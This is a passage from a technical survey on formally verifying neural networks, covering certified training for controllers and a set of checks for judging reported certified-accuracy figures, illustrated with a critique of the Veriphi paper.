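1. Divide B into tens of thousands of smaller boxes.
2. Bound the worst violation in each box and train on these bounds, plus a smaller term for the worst violation that PGD finds.
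3. After each pass, split every unproved box in two, along the dimension that lowers the loss most.
4. After training, give the boxes to α,β-CROWN as the starting point for the final proof.

The table compares CT-BaB with the best earlier method, which trained on counterexamples. The region of attraction appears as a share of B.

| System | State variables | Earlier method: region | Earlier method: proof time | CT-BaB: region | Proof time from scratch | Proof time with training boxes |
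|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, large torque | 2 | 41% | 33 s | 88% | 12 s | 1.8 s |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 6 | 0.06% | 1.1 h | 1.0% | 144 s | 49 s |
| The same, with the state estimated from measurements | 8 | 0.0007% | 8.9 h | 0.11% | over 12 h | 0.8 h |

Training on counterexamples was enough to obtain complete proofs for all three systems, so the loss does not strictly need a sound bound. But training with the bound gave proved regions 2 to 164 times as large, and the proofs took less time once the verifier could reuse the boxes from training. Reuse was essential on the hardest system, where bounds alone had proved 94% of the 20 million boxes left at the end of training, but α,β-CROWN still had to examine 2.7 billion more parts to finish.

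Training with CT-BaB often took longer than with the earlier method, though the total time was lower on the hardest system. All the systems have at most eight state variables. Even with eight, the guarantee covers only about a thousandth of the box, and Shi and colleagues expect that verification may fail in much higher dimensions.

The stability condition can also be met trivially. If V is at least ρ everywhere outside a tiny neighbourhood of the target, the condition applies to almost no states, so a proof is easy but worthless. To prevent this, Shi and colleagues add a loss term that lowers V at randomly chosen states whenever too few of them are inside the region of attraction. A controller reported as "100% verified" may still have a very small region of attraction, so readers also need to know the region's size.

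A safety certificate is a function that marks a set of states as safe. The verifier has to prove that the controller never takes the system out of this set, which is a weaker guarantee than stability. The cersyve benchmark, also in the 2026 competition, includes certificates from before and after fine-tuning. These pairs allow a direct test of whether fine-tuning makes a certificate provable, but only if it has not shrunk the safe set.

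### Penalising the size of the output set

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues train controllers by trial and error without writing a separate rule for each task. They pass a set of disturbed inputs through the controller at once, obtain a set that encloses every possible output, and add a penalty on the size of that set to the usual training objective. Each output in the set has its own gradient, so training can balance performance against robustness. They report that several verification tools could verify the resulting controllers at disturbances that were, in the best case, 9 times larger than for controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning.

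The penalty trains for something close to standard robustness, where small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. This helps if unpredictable outputs make a controller unsafe or hard to verify. But a steady output can also be unsafe. A controller that always returns the same value has the smallest possible output set, yet it would break the rule for the car, because the output has to stay within 1.25 of 2c − q, which ranges from −9.75 to 9.75 over the permitted readings.

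## Judging a reported certified accuracy

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports that 94% of CIFAR-10 images could be certified at small perturbations after adversarial training, and almost none after IBP training. The results in earlier sections show the opposite. At 2/255, IBP training gave a certified accuracy of 55.99% and adversarial training gave roughly zero. Six checks help resolve contradictions like this one, and they apply to any reported certified accuracy. The first few need only the paper itself, and the last concerns what a certificate means when the figure is correct.

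### Radius, norm, denominator and time limit

This check identifies comparisons between figures that measure different things. The first step is to convert the radius to brightness steps, by multiplying by 255 if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Some code rescales the pixels before they reach the network, so it matters whether the radius applies before or after rescaling. If the rescaling divides by a standard deviation of 0.25, a radius of 0.01 afterwards is only 0.0025 on the original scale.

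Image files store brightness in whole steps of 1/255, about 0.0039, so a region with a smaller radius contains no other image that a file could hold. The proof then covers only pixel values between those steps, which can arise when software resizes or averages images but not when an attacker uploads a file.

The denominator can move a result by ten points. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, give enough figures to calculate three versions for one Fashion-MNIST network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25:

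| What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct and certified, out of all test images | 79.54% |
| Certified, whether correct or not, out of all test images | 83.65% |
| Correct and certified, out of correctly classified images | 89.3% |

Only the first number is certified accuracy as defined here. The first two numbers differ by 4.11% of the test set because the network classifies those inputs wrongly and no change within the radius can alter its predictions.

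A longer time limit can only increase the number of images a verifier proves robust, so certified accuracy measured with 60 seconds per image may be lower than the same verifier would reach with 1,000 seconds.

### Sample size

Verification is slow, so many papers verify only a few hundred images. For a certified share p measured on n randomly chosen images, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

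When certified accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points for 100 images, ±4.4 for 500 and ±1 for 10,000. Verifying the whole test set gives an exact result for that set, and the margin then applies to new images from the same source.

The formula fails when the measured accuracy is zero, because it gives a margin of ±0 however small the sample. Mao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of roughly zero on ten images for adversarial training, and the formula can't be used to estimate the uncertainty in that result.

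When two verifiers run on the same images, the images on which they disagree are more informative than the two separate margins. Suppose one verifier proves robustness for 100 of 200 images, and the other proves it for the same 100 plus four more. If the two were equally good, all four disagreements would favor the second only one time in sixteen. The two-point difference is therefore fairly good evidence that the second verifier is better, even though each result has a margin of almost ±7 points.

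### Training seed

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. If a paper's comparison uses only one trained network per method, a method can look better just because its seed was lucky.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST with ordinary training, changing only the seed. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, allowing five minutes per image. They then did the same for networks that recognise frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. They compared each network's result on the first 50 images with its result on the other 50 to check whether a seed that did well on one half also did well on the other.

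| Images | Radius | Mean certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

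The standard deviation in accuracy on MNIST was 0.057 percentage points, about 500 times smaller than the 28.9 points at radius 0.007. Part of this difference arose because Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together.

The choice of radius matters even more. Le and Cao picked radii in the range where the certified share falls from high to low, and on MNIST it falls very steeply. The mean drops by 59 points between 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A seed that changed the radius a network can tolerate by 0.001, a quarter of a brightness step, would therefore change its certified share by about 30 points. So the spread in certified share could reflect seeds changing the provable radius by only about a seventh. The spread would have to be small at a radius where nearly every image can be certified,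 or nearly none.

Testing on only 100 images can't explain the MNIST result. Sampling alone would give a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other. But on the Mars photographs, most of the standard deviations are close to 5 points, so much of that variation could come from which images were sampled. The correlations there are also very uncertain, because with ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

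Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the largest improvements in eleven papers on certified robustness, which range from 2 to almost 10 points, and conclude that such improvements are probably unconvincing. They fairly criticize the papers for not reporting confidence intervals, but their conclusion doesn't follow, because they tested networks with ordinary training at radii where provable robustness is collapsing. It is better to compare an improvement with the spread across seeds for the same training method at the same radius. If that standard deviation were 0.5 points, for example, two single runs of the same method would differ by more than 1.4 points only about 5% of the time, so an improvement of 7 points would be convincing. If it were 5 points, the same improvement could easily be luck.

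Variation across random seeds matters for claims about a training method. Someone who deploys one particular network needs proofs only for that network, and results from other seeds don't affect those proofs.

### Tuning on the test images

Choosing the best of many networks by their test results makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose someone trains 100 equally good networks and measures each on 500 images. If their certified accuracy is near 50%, each result has a standard deviation of 2.2 points from chance alone. The best of 100 independent results is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner would look 5.6 points better than it is. With 10,000 images, the effect would be 1.25 points. In practice the effect is smaller because all the networks are tested on the same images, which makes their results correlated.

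Kaulen and colleagues note that most papers on certified training don't disclose how the researchers tuned their settings or what they tuned for. It therefore helps to check whether the researchers used a validation set and how many configurations they tried.

The same applies to seeds. Picking a network on validation images and then reporting its result on untouched test images is ordinary model selection. Le and Cao call it unsound to pick the seed with the highest certified robustness, but whether it is depends on which images are used to pick it.

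### Soundness of the code and of the deployed network

Because a wrong proof goes unnoticed when nobody finds a counterexample, the developers of *SoundnessBench* built problems for which they already knew the answer:

1. They generated random inputs and labels, and for half of the inputs chose a point near the edge of the region to serve as a counterexample.
2. They trained a network to misclassify each chosen point by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else.
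3. They attacked the finished network with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, along with a second suite of attacks, and kept only the counterexamples that nothing had found.

The test contained 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, so any tool that reports a proof for a problem with one of these counterexamples is wrong. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported false proofs on two networks, and the 2023 version of Marabou did so on three. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a library they share, which mishandled some averaging layers. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two tools is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems if they share code.

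PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs in this test, but a tool can also avoid false proofs by proving very little. On one group of networks, PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 45%.

Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use, because verifiers model exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds after every operation. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of additions. In standard double precision, calculating from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together.

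Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how large this gap can be. They altered an MNIST network so that its behaviour depended on such numerical details. Its accuracy was 98.11% in some environments and 0.11% in others. Each of the ten verifier configurations they tried missed the problem in at least two of the four main tests.

They designed these networks to deceive. Rounding normally changes the scores of an honestly trained network very little, so the gap matters most when the network comes from an untrusted source or when proved margins are close to zero. According to Szász and colleagues, a verifier could close the gap by following the exact precision, rounding and order of operations of the deployed network, if these never vary. A report should therefore name both the software and hardware used for the proofs and those on which the network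 will run.

Formally proving a verifier's code correct can rule out programming errors. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a language whose tools check that a program meets its specification. They did so partly because an existing certifier for Lipschitz networks was flawed. On a network they had specially prepared, that certifier reported 98.42% certified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks then succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified, so the true robust accuracy over all 10,000 images was at most about 13%.

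They also found a problem in the method itself. A Lipschitz certificate needs an upper limit on how much each layer can stretch a vector, but power iteration, the usual way to estimate this, approaches the true value from below. For example, a layer that doubles one input and leaves another unchanged has a true factor of 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), power iteration gives 1.58 and then 1.96. Stopping at 1.58 would make the certified radius 27% too large. The verified certifier uses Gram iteration, which gives 2.24 and then 2.03 for the same layer. Every value is a valid upper limit, so stopping early only makes the certified radius smaller than it could be.

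On MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, the verified certifier proved predictions stable on 95.74% of the images, and the unverified one on 95.76%. The verified certifier's restriction to fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms was a bigger drawback than this loss of precision. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, the network reached 57.7% clean accuracy and 35.95% certified accuracy, compared with 78.1% for the best unverified result. The proof also assumes a few mathematical facts and doesn't cover some floating-point issues.

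### What a certificate covers

A certificate shows that the prediction is the same throughout one region. Computing certified accuracy also involves checking that prediction against the test label. In deployment there are no labels to check against, and a verifier can certify a wrong prediction.

In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens on images of German traffic signs. A convolutional network with ordinary training misclassified 7.3% of the images. At a radius of about 0.003, the verifier certified correct predictions for roughly 75% of all images and wrong predictions for 1%, so only about one in 75 certified predictions was wrong. Rejecting every uncertified prediction would remove most of the errors, but it would also discard correct predictions for about 18% of all images.

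Certified accuracy only estimates how often similar inputs outside the test set will be robust, and each new input needs its own proof.

A new input may also be nothing like the training data. Franco and colleagues prove that, for almost any direction, a ReLU network becomes certifiably robust at points far enough out. In the two-neuron example, the margin is 2.5 − a₁ − a₂, so at the distant input x₁ = 100, x₂ = 0 it is −197.5, and the network confidently predicts the other class. No change smaller than 98.75 can reverse that prediction. Far from the origin the network is linear, so the gap between the scores grows with distance while the effect of a fixed perturbation does not. The certified radius therefore grows roughly in proportion to the distance, although the network has learned nothing about such inputs.

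Pixel values have a limited range, so real images can't move arbitrarily far away, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme case is unlikely in practice. They therefore also tested whether familiar images have larger certified radii than images from other collections. They measured the chance that a random familiar image has a larger radius than a random image from another collection, so 50% means the radius is useless for telling them apart.

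For MNIST networks, the score was between 78% and 94%, so unfamiliar images tended to be harder to certify. For adversarially trained traffic-sign networks, it was between 55% and 70%. It fell to 18.9% for one traffic-sign network that had extra training to make it less confident on unfamiliar images, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar set. The verifier certified more of these photographs of animals and vehicles than images of traffic signs, so a system that relies on certificates needs a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. Standard detection methods scored above 97% on the same network.

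### Applying the checks to *Veriphi*

Deshmukh and colleagues verified 512 random CIFAR-10 images at each of five radii, with a limit of 60 seconds per image.

| Radius | Brightness steps | Ordinary training | IBP, trained at 2/255 | Adversarial, trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 82% | 78% | 94% |
| 0.002 | 0.51 | 55% | 51% | 90% |
| 0.004 | 1.02 | 13% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.006 | 1.53 | 1% | 1% | 67% |
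| 0.008 | 2.04 | 0% | 0% | 58% |

The two headline figures come from different radii. At 0.001, adversarial training gives 94%, ordinary training 82% and IBP 78%. The region around each image at that radius contains no other image that a file could store. IBP falls to 1% only at 0.006. The last row, where adversarial training gives 58%, is the one to compare with the usual results at 2/255.

Sampling error doesn't explain the gap. The margin is about ±2 points at 94% and ±4 at 58%.

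A bigger problem is that it's unclear which images the percentages cover. Deshmukh and colleagues define a verified image as one whose true class provably scores highest. If the percentages were ordinary certified accuracy under that definition, the adversarially trained network would need a clean accuracy of at least about 94%, since a misclassified image can't pass. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, CNN-7 reached only 91.27% with ordinary training and 78.71% with adversarial training at 8/255. Tobler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which is fully connected like the *Veriphi* network, reached 57.7%. So the percentages probably cover only correctly classified images, or count stable predictions whatever the label. Deshmukh and colleagues don't report the clean accuracy that would settle the question. If it were 57.7% and the percentages covered only correctly classified images, the reported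 94% and 58% would correspond to certified accuracies of 54% and 33%.

The comparison between training methods is also uneven. The adversarial network was trained at four times the radius of the IBP network. The IBP loss never had more than half the weight, and the ordinary loss had the rest. At every radius, the IBP network's result is within sampling error of the ordinary network's, which suggests that the certified part of the loss had hardly any effect. Deshmukh and colleagues propose that intervals fail because CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, four times as many as MNIST images. But Mao and colleagues obtained 55.99% with IBP on images of that size, so input size alone can't be the reason.

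The MNIST results are also inconsistent. A larger region includes the smaller one, so a fixed network's certified share should not rise with the radius, apart from small effects of sampling, loose bounds or timeouts. Yet the share for IBP rises from 18% at radius 0.01 to 77% at 0.06. The columns may report different networks, but the download pages for the trained networks show the same pattern within a single network. The page for *TRM MNIST IBP (ε=0.01)* lists 61% at radius 0.06 and 75% at 0.08, a rise of about five standard errors.

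These pages also differ from the paper on the set-up. For the network with the 78% result, *TRM MNIST IBP (ε=0.15)* gives the training radius as 0.15 in one place and 0.15/255 in another, while the paper gives 1/255. In *TRM CIFAR-10 PGD*, ludwigw describes the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network as having 105.8 million parameters and 50 epochs of training, while the paper gives about 191,000 parameters and 100 epochs. It is therefore unclear which network the percentages belong to.

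The result is plausible in part, because adversarial training at a radius well above the test radius can make proofs much easier, as it did for CNN-A on CIFAR-10. A fair test of whether adversarial training beats IBP would use the same range of training radii for both methods, tune both on validation images, and report clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 2/255 over all test images.
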